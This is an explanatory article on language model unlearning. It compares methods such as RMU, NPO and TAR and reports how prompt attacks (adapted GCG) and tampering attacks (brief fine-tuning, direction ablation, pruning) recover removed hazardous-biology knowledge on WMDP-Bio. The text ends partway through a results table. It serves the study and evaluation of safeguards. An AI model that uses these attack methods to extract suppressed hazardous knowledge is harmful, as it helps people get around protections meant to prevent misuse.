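# Comparing language model unlearning methods under many attacks

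## What is language model unlearning, and what does attacking it show?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that knowledge is usually personal data, copyrighted text or information that could help someone build a weapon. A model picks up all of it by learning to predict the next word across trillions of words of mostly web text, and nobody can remove all the unwanted material from a collection that large before training.

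The obvious remedy is to delete the offending documents and train again from scratch. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats this retrained model as the ideal that unlearning tries to approximate. But a full training run costs too much to repeat every time someone invokes the "right to be forgotten" under European or Californian law, and outside auditors usually lack the data to do it even once. Developers therefore fine-tune the finished model instead, which means training it a little further, on a small amount of text, towards a different goal.

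A second motive for unlearning hazardous knowledge is to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Companies already train models to refuse dangerous questions, but users keep finding new jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an unlearned model would be safer because even a successful jailbreak couldn't extract knowledge the model no longer had. The attack studies test that claim.

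### The objective and three ways to meet it

Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set holds what the model is meant to lose, for instance papers on enhancing pandemic viruses. The retain set holds material that should survive, such as general biology or Wikipedia articles. Without a retain set the damage spreads, because a network does not store each topic in its own compartment. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general objective as

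$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ the forget and retain sets, and $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ the losses that training minimizes. The number $\lambda$ sets how much retention counts relative to forgetting. If it is too small, unlearning breaks the model, and if it is too large, the model forgets little. Methods differ mainly in their choice of $\ell_f$, which Fan and colleagues use to sort twelve of them into three families.

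Divergence-based methods push the model's output probabilities on the forget set away from the original's. The crudest is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards so that each step makes the forget-set text less likely. Its loss has no floor. Training goes on pushing against text that the model can no longer produce, and soon the model outputs gibberish on every subject. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called this catastrophic collapse and designed NPO to avoid it:

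$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The fraction, $r$, is the probability of the forget-set answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As $r$ falls towards zero, so does the loss, which can go no lower. Differentiating the loss shows that each NPO step equals a gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, so the steps shrink as the answer becomes less likely. This factor is 1 at the start and, with $\beta = 1$, about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. With a smaller $\beta$ the steps shrink later, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Even so, *An Adversarial Perspective on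 Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that plain NPO quickly wrecked the model when the target was a whole field of knowledge, and a retain loss had to be added.

Representation-based methods leave the outputs alone and disturb the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. The best known is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced together with their benchmark. Its forget loss is

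$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\left\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at a chosen layer for token $t$ (a word or piece of a word) in a forget-set text of $L_x$ tokens. The loss measures its squared distance from $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ scaled up by a constant $c$. Training therefore makes a few early layers produce the same noise whenever dangerous material appears, which leaves the later layers without usable input. The retain term also measures squared distance, but from the original model's activations on harmless text. Łucki and colleagues observed that once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt to an RMU model, the activations stay distorted for every token after it.

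Rejection-based methods train the model to decline or play ignorant. In the simplest, IDK ("I don't know"), the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\; y\in D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is the ordinary training loss on questions $x$ from the forget set, except that the answer $y$ comes from $D_{\text{IDK}}$, a list of refusals. Of the three losses, it is the most similar to ordinary safety training, and some studies use DPO, a method in this family, to represent safety training.

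The other methods that the studies test are mostly variations on these ideas.

| Method | Family | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | divergence | Raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set |
| SimNPO | divergence | Drops the original model from NPO's formula and adjusts for answer length |
| NPO+SAM | divergence, built to resist attack | Seeks weights around which small changes barely affect the forgetting |
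| NPO+IRM | divergence, built to resist attack | Adds a penalty meant to keep the forgetting stable under later training on other tasks |
| RR | representation | Turns activations on forget topics at right angles to the original ones |
| RepNoise | representation | Makes activations on harmful text resemble random (Gaussian) noise |
| PB&J | representation | Learns projections of the activations that hurt the forget set most and other outputs least |
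| RMU+LAT | representation, built to resist attack | Runs RMU while an adversary perturbs the hidden activations |
| TAR | representation, built to resist attack | Simulates a short fine-tuning attack at each training step and trains against it |
| DPO | rejection | Raises the probability of a refusal relative to that of the true answer |
| IDK+AP | rejection | Trains refusals on forget questions and normal answers on retain questions |
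| ELM | rejection | Imitates the original model's output when prompted to write as a novice |
| AltPO | fits none neatly | Trains towards invented but plausible answers and away from the true ones |

AltPO does not fit neatly into this scheme because it replaces the original answer with a false one, whereas a rejection-based method replaces it with a refusal. Qiu and colleagues describe the wider approach as training on "substitute responses".

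The NPO, RMU and IDK losses all measure the model's outputs, or its activations at some layer, when it processes forget-set text normally. None of them measures whether the fact is still stored in the weights. A model can therefore reach a very low loss either by losing the knowledge or by losing only its usual way of retrieving it, and the training figures don't distinguish the two.

### Attacks, by the access they need

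Researchers tell the two apart by attacking the unlearned model and measuring how much of what it unlearned comes back. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks that change only the input from "tampering" attacks, which change the model's activations or weights.

| Access | Attack | Principle |
|---|---|---|
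| Prompts only | Hand-written prompts | Reframe the question, add context or examples, or change the language |
| Prompts only | Optimized prompts | Search by algorithm for a string that raises accuracy when added to the question |
| Activations | Probes and logit lens | Read the answer out of intermediate layers without changing anything |
| Activations | Latent perturbation | Add an optimized vector to the input embeddings or to a hidden layer |
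| Activations | Direction ablation | Remove one direction from the activations while the model runs |
| Weights | Out-of-domain fine-tuning | Train further on data unrelated to the forget set |
| Weights | In-domain relearning | Train further on forget-set or closely related data |
| Weights | Pruning | Set selected weights to zero |
| Weights | Quantization | Store weights at lower precision, which can round away small edits |

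These categories overlap slightly, because many prompt-search algorithms need the model's weights to guide the search but produce text that anyone can paste into a chat window.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a model's weights can run every attack in the table. Customers of a fine-tuning service can run some of them. For a model available only through a chat interface, only the attacks in the prompt rows are a direct threat. Li and colleagues intended RMU for that closed setting, so an attack on its activations doesn't contradict their claims, but it does give evidence about what the weights still contain.

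### What success and failure prove

Suppose an unlearned model scores near chance on virology questions. Someone then fine-tunes it briefly on encyclopedia articles unrelated to virology, and its score returns to its level before unlearning. The articles cannot have supplied the answers, so the answers were still in the weights and unlearning had only blocked access to them.

Łucki and colleagues turn this inference into a test, under which unlearning for safety has failed if even one method recovers significant accuracy without updating the weights, or by updating them on data that shares little or no information with the target knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reasoned the same way when retraining on benign data undid two unlearning methods, RMU and the older LLMU. A July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still cites Łucki and colleagues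 for the view that existing methods mainly obscure knowledge, much as safety training does.

Attacks differ in how strongly they show that the knowledge was still in the model. Direction ablation is strong evidence because it changes no weights and removes something from the computation. Out-of-domain fine-tuning is nearly as strong, provided the data is unrelated to the forgotten knowledge. In-domain relearning is ambiguous because text from the forget set can teach the model the facts again, so the argument has to rest on how quickly accuracy recovers. A handful of papers cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand varied questions, so if training on that few restores accuracy on all of them, most of the knowledge was already present.

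A prompt optimized for one question might force the model to give the right letter, regardless of what the weights contain. Che and colleagues therefore required each attack to be universal, meaning that one string or perturbation had to work across all questions. This helps because a string that makes the model favour "B" on every question would not improve the score on a test with mixed answers.

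A failed attack supports much weaker conclusions than a successful one. It shows only that one attack didn't work, and there are a great many others to try. Che and colleagues point out that the possible prompts of just 20 tokens far outnumber the particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. In their own study, Che and colleagues tried translated questions and prompts packed with many examples, found both consistently ineffective and dropped them. If they had tried only those attacks, the models would have looked secure, but fine-tuning restored much of the knowledge for most of the same unlearning methods.

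In early tests, GCG, a standard algorithm for optimizing prompts, reportedly could not break RMU. Łucki and colleagues then adapted GCG to RMU's defence and recovered a good deal of the targeted knowledge. For this reason, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores each method by the highest accuracy that any of a diverse set of jailbreaks achieves, since an average would let several failed attacks hide one that works.

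### The benchmarks, and a common measure of recovery

Most of the attack studies rely on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions used as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the wider WMDP benchmark, which also covers cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous material, because publishing the material itself would defeat the purpose. According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score does not make the model dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together. Testers usually count the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal cannot hide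 what it would have picked. Multiple-choice scoring has flaws, but it makes results easy to compare.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on invented facts that nobody could have known beforehand. It used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts enter only through fine-tuning, researchers can train a second copy that never saw the chosen authors with little compute, and compare the unlearned model with it. WMDP-Bio doesn't allow this comparison because models learn the biology during pretraining, and no copy exists that was trained without it.

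*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses real text and has versions for news and books. GPT-4 wrote its knowledge questions from excerpts. Each question had to be unanswerable from common knowledge and have a short answer copied exactly from the text. As with TOFU, the model normally learns the material by fine-tuning before unlearning. Fan and colleagues found that this fine-tuning substantially weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, which is partly why they chose WMDP as their main benchmark. It also limits how far results carry over to knowledge from pretraining, since a model may store recently fine-tuned facts differently from facts it met many times during pretraining.

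The studies also measure utility, which is how well the model still does on everything it was not meant to forget. They use MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In the tests by Łucki and colleagues, RMU lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score by more than 34 points but its MMLU score by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. Based on those two scores alone, RMU appears to remove the targeted knowledge and little else.

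Raw accuracy after an attack is hard to compare across studies, because models start at different levels and methods push them down by different amounts. A recovered share puts the results on one scale:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after attack} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

For example, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%, and the adapted GCG attack raised it back to 53.9%. The attack regained 24.0 of the 34.5 lost points, a recovered share of about 70%. The share is 0% if an attack recovers none of the lost points, 100% if it recovers all of them, and higher still if the attacked model outscores the original.

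Chance performance cancels out of both differences, so the share needs no correction for guessing. The share is unstable when unlearning removed little, because the denominator is then small and a few lucky answers can change the result a lot. Łucki and colleagues had the same problem with WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the gap between the original and unlearned models was much narrower, so they put the biology results first. The share also doesn't show whether a method lowered accuracy by ruining the model, so it needs a utility score beside it.

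### Eight tests on one model

The practice of running many different tests on an unlearned model dates to February 2024, when Lynch, Guo and colleagues released *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They first reviewed seventeen earlier papers. Nearly all had checked whether the model forgot the target, and most had checked whether it kept its other abilities, but only one had tried relearning through fine-tuning and none had tried jailbreak prompts.

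They studied "Who's Harry Potter", a model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic content replaced everything specific to the novels. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 grade how well the model could continue Potter-related passages. This score, which they called Familiarity, was 77% lower than the original model's.

The unlearned model did well on some of the eight tests. Its Familiarity stayed below the original's when Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, though the original also did poorly in those languages. It also beat a trivial baseline, the original model instructed to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. Two jailbreak prompts raised its Familiarity only modestly. Supplying the opening lines of the first book, or a summary, also raised it. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences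 from the novels, about a tenth of the series, brought the model close to the original's baseline, but this is relearning from a fairly large amount of in-domain text, so some of the gain may be new learning. The unlearning also affected related subjects such as English mythology and the production of the films.

The two most damaging tests did not involve teaching the model anything. When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead of requesting continuations, the original model's lead shrank sharply on two-option questions, and the unlearned model did better on short-answer ones. Probes of the unlearned model's internal activations recovered the answers to easy questions as accurately as probes of the original's. The Familiarity metric gives higher scores to text full of Potter-specific terms, which the unlearning method had trained the model to avoid, so the metric suited the method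 unusually well.

Harry Potter is still used as a test case. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le automatically generated adversarial endings for prompts and used them to extract details of the novels from models that had seemed successfully unlearned. Lynch and colleagues had examined only one model, made with one unlearning method, so their results could not show whether the weakness was specific to that method or common to unlearning in general. Finding out required running the same attacks against several methods.

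## What happened when eight methods faced eleven attacks?

In February 2025, Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to the same model, ran the same eleven attacks on every version, and recorded how far each attack raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio. For seven of the eight methods, fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy, sometimes in a single training step. TAR was the exception, but it had also left the model barely able to write.

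An earlier paper from the project, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2024), tested eight methods against ten attacks and reported that 50 steps of fine-tuning could undo the unlearning. The 2025 paper lowered that figure to 16 steps.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Every model in the study started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with eight billion weights. Che and colleagues used 1,600 excerpts from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 excerpts of Wikipedia text as the retain set, each at most 512 tokens long. They tuned the training so that the unlearning built up gradually, and saved eight checkpoints per method (copies of the model at even intervals during training). This gave them 64 models, from lightly to heavily unlearned. They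 also included a TAR model that its developers had already released, for a total of 65.

Six of the eight methods are representation-based, one (GradDiff) is divergence-based, and one (ELM) is rejection-based, so the results support comparisons between methods much better than comparisons between families. PB&J, one of the representation-based methods, is called K-FADE in the final version of the paper and in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), which describes the algorithm in detail.

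The attacks differed enormously in how much compute they needed. The table below shows the number of forward passes, in which the model processes a text, and backward passes, which calculate how a change to the input or the weights would affect the result.

| Attack | Principle | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Swaps tokens in a string, guided by gradients | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
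| AutoPrompt | An older gradient-guided search over tokens | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| BEAST | Builds a string from tokens the model finds likely | 630 | 0 |
| PAIR (adapted) | A second language model writes and revises the string | 1,920 | 0 |
| Human prompt | Researchers write a prefix by hand | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding perturbation | Adds an optimized vector to the input embeddings | 600 | 600 |
| Latent perturbation | Adds an optimized vector at the fifth layer | 600 | 600 |
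| Pruning | Sets the least important 15% of weights to zero | 224 | 0 |
| Benign LoRA | Fine-tunes on Wikipedia text | 1–16 | 1–16 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes on biology papers | 1–16 | 1–16 |
| Full fine-tuning | Fine-tunes every weight on biology papers | 1–16 | 1–16 |

LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. The pass counts are only a rough guide to compute, because some attacks processed longer texts than others. Still, the gap between thousands of passes for GCG and at most 16 for fine-tuning is too wide for text length to explain.

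The attacks also used different training material. For the prompt and activation attacks, Che and colleagues used 64 WMDP-Bio questions that they held out of the test. Fine-tuning used only papers or, in the benign version, Wikipedia. If the scores rose because of familiarity with the test format, the prompt attacks should have had the advantage.

### How the paper scores unlearning before any attack

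To choose one checkpoint per method, Che and colleagues needed a number that rewards forgetting and penalizes damage. Their unlearning score for an unlearned model $M'$, made from an original model $M$, is

$$S_{\text{unlearn}}(M') = \frac{\left[S_{\text{WMDP}}(M)-S_{\text{WMDP}}(M')\right]-\left[S_{\text{utility}}(M)-S_{\text{utility}}(M')\right]}{S_{\text{WMDP}}(M)-S_{\text{WMDP}}(\text{rand})}$$

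The first bracket is the accuracy lost on WMDP-Bio, and the second is the utility lost elsewhere. The denominator is the most accuracy a model can lose on WMDP-Bio before it reaches random guessing, here 0.70 minus 0.25. A model that drops to random guessing on WMDP-Bio and keeps all its other abilities scores 1. The original model scores 0, and so does a model that loses as much utility as it loses accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

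Utility is a weighted average of three benchmarks. MMLU and AGIEval, which both use multiple-choice questions, each count for a quarter. MT-Bench counts for half because it is the only one that requires long written answers and so tests whether the model is still fluent. The original model's utility is 0.65. RR reduced utility by 0.01, to 0.64, and reduced WMDP-Bio by 0.44. Its score is the difference between those two drops, 0.43, divided by 0.45, or 0.96. TAR's drop on WMDP-Bio was almost as large, at 0.42, but its utility fell by 0.38, so its score is 0.09.

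The choice of weights has a large effect. If MMLU were the only measure of utility, TAR would score 0.71 and GradDiff 0.73. Both would look reasonable because their models could still answer general multiple-choice questions correctly fairly often, even though they couldn't write.

### The results, method by method

The next table gives results for the checkpoint of each method with the best unlearning score. Accuracies are fractions, with chance at 0.25, and MT-Bench scores range from 0 to 1. The three utility columns and the unlearning score were measured before any attack.

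| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
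| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before any attack, RR and ELM both reduced the model's accuracy on hazardous biology to roughly chance, with little loss of other abilities. After the most effective tampering attack, accuracy rose back to 0.71 for ELM and 0.66 for RR. A high unlearning score therefore did not show that the knowledge was gone, and a developer who chose a method by that score would have chosen one of the three that allowed the most hazardous knowledge to be recovered.

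Prompt attacks raised scores far less than tampering did. For five methods (GradDiff, RepNoise, RR, TAR and PB&J), the best of the five prompt attacks gained two points or less. Tampering raised four of those five methods to between 0.64 and 0.67. Testing RepNoise with prompts alone would have shown a gain of one point and missed another 35.

The original model, which had unlearned nothing, serves as a control. The best prompt attack raised its score by five points, presumably by helping it use what it knew a little better. RMU gained eight points from prompts and RMU+LAT seven, so part of those gains may have little to do with unlearning. ELM's gain of 14 points is harder to explain that way.

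### Ranking the methods by three yardsticks

The results table supports at least three rankings of the methods. Final accuracy is what the attacker ends up with, so it matters most to someone worried about misuse. The increase is how much accuracy the attack added, which counts against a method that started with very low accuracy. The recovered share is the fraction of the unlearning that the attack undid. For RMU under tampering, it is (0.57 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26), or 0.70.

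| Method | Tampering: final accuracy | Tampering: increase | Tampering: recovered share | Prompts: final accuracy | Prompts: increase | Prompts: recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| RMU | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| PB&J | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| RepNoise | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
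| RR | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| GradDiff | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| ELM | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1.02 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Under tampering, the three measures rank the methods almost identically. TAR comes first and ELM last on all three, and the only difference is that RMU+LAT and PB&J tie on final accuracy but are slightly apart on the other two. That gap is meaningless, because the standard error on a single accuracy in this range is about 1.3 points with about 1,270 questions, and the published figures are rounded to whole points. The five methods between 0.64 and 0.67 are best treated as tied, with RMU clearly better than them and ELM probably worse.

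The rankings differ more after prompt attacks. By final accuracy, GradDiff is the most resistant method and RMU+LAT the least. By increase or recovered share, ELM is the least resistant, and PB&J moves from fifth place to a virtual tie for first. PB&J's final accuracy of 0.32 is almost entirely accuracy that it never removed. RMU+LAT also finished high after only a modest gain, because its accuracy was already 0.32 before the attacks. Final accuracy depends on both how much a method removed and how well the removal held. The increase and the recovered share isolate how well the removal held, but a method that removed almost nothing could look very secure by those measures.

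Tampering also raised the original model's score, from 0.70 to 0.71, and ELM ended at the same 0.71. ELM's share of 1.02 therefore doesn't mean that the attack taught it new biology.

RMU+LAT, meant as a sturdier version of RMU, removed less than plain RMU in this study (0.32 against 0.26), gained about as much from prompts, and finished seven points higher after tampering. Its training against perturbed activations brought no visible benefit against fine-tuning.

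### Sixteen steps, or one

The large recoveries came mostly from fine-tuning. Che and colleagues ran nine fine-tuning attacks, which differed in their text, number of examples, learning rate and whether they trained all the weights or only those added by LoRA. They report that none used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. At least one tampering attack recovered more than 30 points against each of the six methods that had kept the model usable.

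The most extreme attack updated the weights just once, on a batch of 64 excerpts, and raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR must be one of the two exceptions, since no attack raised its score by nearly that much.

The text for that step came from WMDP's biology retain set, a collection of papers outside the hazardous topics, and totaled at most 33,000 tokens at 512 tokens per excerpt. That is far too little to have taught the model the answers in one update, so nearly all of the recovered accuracy must have come from knowledge already in the weights.

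The choice of retain set might partly explain why the unlearning was so easy to undo. The unlearning runs used Wikipedia text to preserve the model's abilities, so training contained very little that distinguished hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The methods may have suppressed technical biology in general, in which case a little fine-tuning on ordinary biology papers would restore the hazardous knowledge too. Che and colleagues did not test this. The retain set would also explain why the benign attack was comparatively mild, because that attack used the same kind of Wikipedia text as the unlearning runs.

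There is a discrepancy in the budgets. The paper's appendix lists nine fine-tuning runs, and four of them exceed the stated limits:

| Run | Training text | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-1 | Hazardous biology | 400 | 25 |
| Full-2 | Hazardous biology | 64 | 16 |
| Full-3 | Harmless biology | 64 | 2 |
| Full-4 | Harmless biology | 64 | 1 |
| LoRA-1 | Hazardous biology | 400 | 50 |
| LoRA-2 | Harmless biology | 400 | 50 |
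| LoRA-3 | Hazardous biology | 64 | 16 |
| LoRA-4 | Harmless biology | 64 | 16 |
| Benign-1 | Wikipedia | 400 | 50 |

The 50-step runs match the figure in the 2024 workshop paper, so the appendix may describe an older set of experiments. Or the longer runs may have produced some of the best results in the main table, in which case the claim "within 16 steps" is too strong for those methods. The one-step result holds in either case. Even 400 short excerpts are a trivial amount of data for anyone who has the weights.

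### Why TAR's resistance counts for little

On the attack figures alone, TAR wins easily. Its developers trained it against simulated fine-tuning, and the paper's text says that only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than ten points. (The results table puts its largest gain from any attack at eight points. The paper does not reconcile the two figures, but both are far below the gains for every other method.)

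In this study, TAR resisted attack but did not leave a model worth using. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, close to the 0.10 that Che and colleagues give as the test's floor. When they read the outputs, they found that the TAR and GradDiff models often struggled with basic fluency. An unlearning method has to keep the model useful as well as resist attack, because a developer could get perfect resistance just by overwriting the model's weights with random numbers.

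Damage to the model alone does not explain the resistance, though. GradDiff did just as much damage, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, and tampering still recovered 93% of the knowledge GradDiff had removed. Training against a simulated attacker probably did make the knowledge harder to recover. The study does not show whether any method can achieve this with less damage to the model.

TAR's numbers could make it look better or worse than it is. The simulated attacker in TAR's training took 16 steps, the same as the longest attack that the paper's text describes, so the test may not have gone beyond what TAR had prepared the model for. But eight of the nine TAR models are checkpoints from a training run of only 200 steps that Che and colleagues carried out themselves, and better settings might have done less harm. The 65 models also include the developers' own release, but the results table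 doesn't list it separately.

*TamperBench* (2026) later tuned nine tampering attacks to each of 21 open-weight models and found that defences of this type, added after pretraining, were largely unsuccessful.

### Can fine-tuning stand in for prompts nobody has tried?

Che and colleagues argue that tampering attacks such as fine-tuning are informative even for a company that keeps its weights private and is worried about prompts that users may discover later. They compare this to engineers testing a building under loads well beyond what it will carry. To check the claim, they treated their prompt attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones and examined whether the tampering results would have predicted how well those attacks worked.

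Fine-tuning gave a good upper estimate of what prompt attacks could recover. The better of a LoRA attack and a full fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so if a short fine-tuning run recovers little, prompts like these are unlikely to recover much more. However, the estimate can be much too high. For PB&J, tampering gained 33 points, while the best prompt gained one. A company that relied on the higher figure might abandon a model that users could not exploit through prompts.

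The effects of milder tampering correlated more closely with the prompt results. Models that gained more from embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning or benign fine-tuning also tended to gain more from prompts. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst prompt result, including tampering attacks among the candidates raised the correlation modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83. Including them did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt result.

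The eleven attacks also overlapped heavily. Che and colleagues tabulated the gains of all 65 models under all eleven attacks, weighted models with better unlearning scores more heavily, and applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that can reproduce most of the variation. Three patterns accounted for 89% of it, which suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses. Some of that overlap comes from the choice of attacks, since the prompt attacks correlated with one another at between 0.78 and 0.97 and so behaved almost like a single attack. The clearest division was between fine-tuning on biology papers and all the other attacks. As a stricter check, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran their own prompt attack and kept it secret from the other authors. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models, down from 64, and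 its correlations with the other attacks were weaker, although pruning and benign fine-tuning still tracked it.

The same approach gave similar results for ordinary safety training. Che and colleagues measured how often attacks produced harmful answers from nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and one had been trained to comply with anything. Fine-tuning broke every safety-trained version. Three patterns covered 96% of the variation, but that is much less surprising with only nine models. Nine models were also too few to establish whether the results of tampering predicted the success of single prompts.

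### Limits of the comparison

Every model in the study descends from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently, and they did not test whether RMU's lead over the other usable methods would hold with another base model. They also wrote or adapted the training settings for all eight methods, so a method may have ranked low partly because those settings did not suit it.

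Multiple-choice scoring also limits the results, because it shows only that an attacked model can pick the right option, not that it can explain a procedure. The results table gives utility only for the models before the attacks, so it can't show whether an attacked GradDiff model regained its fluency or only its ability to choose answer letters. The UK AI Security Institute supplied a partial check, a separate biology evaluation whose scores correlated with WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64. After Che and colleagues accounted for that correlation, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio was little help in predicting performance on the institute's test, so gains on one measure of a hazard don't necessarily carry over to another.

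Finally, the attacks were standard ones. Che and colleagues chose eleven for variety and prominence, and ran the same eleven against every method without adapting any to a particular defence. This makes the comparison fair, but a real attacker could tailor an attack to the defence. The best prompt attack in their study recovered 18% of what RMU had removed, whereas the adapted GCG attack by Łucki and colleagues recovered about 70% on a different base model.

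## How much knowledge returns when the attack is adapted to the method?

Che and colleagues ran the same standard attacks against every method. Łucki and colleagues had instead adapted their attacks to unlearning, and to RMU in particular, in a study released a few months earlier, in September 2024, and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Their most effective attack restored all of the biology accuracy that RMU had removed, without changing any weights. NPO resisted the attacks better, but it had done more damage to the rest of the model, and longer fine-tuning also reversed its unlearning.

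### Three models and five attacks

Łucki and colleagues worked with Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with seven billion parameters. For RMU, they used the version that Li and colleagues had released. They trained the NPO model themselves, along with a DPO model to represent ordinary safety training. If unlearning really removes knowledge, the unlearned models should withstand attacks that break the DPO model, which was trained only to refuse.

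NPO and DPO need questions with answers, but WMDP supplies only documents. Łucki and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mini write about 10,000 four-option questions from each of WMDP's document collections. On hazardous questions, DPO training favoured one of 80 stock refusals over the correct option, while NPO training made the correct option less likely. The NPO and DPO models were thus trained on questions in the same format as the test, whereas the RMU model was trained on running text, which complicates every comparison between RMU and the other two methods.

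The attacker in this study has the unlearned model's weights and either the original model or a good substitute for it. The five attacks are the logit lens, fine-tuning, direction ablation, a version of GCG adapted to unlearning, and pruning. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio and 58.1% on MMLU. The next table shows both scores, in percent, for each protected model. A dash means an MMLU score would be meaningless or the paper gives none.

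| Attack | RMU: WMDP-Bio | RMU: MMLU | NPO: WMDP-Bio | NPO: MMLU | DPO: WMDP-Bio | DPO: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 57.1 | 29.5 | 52.1 | 27.9 | 49.7 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | – | 38.6 | – | 48.2 | – |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 58.0 | 47.4 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 51.2 |
| Direction ablation | 64.7 | 57.3 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| Adapted GCG | 53.9 | – | 46.0 | – | 49.0 | – |
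| Pruning | 54.0 | 56.5 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

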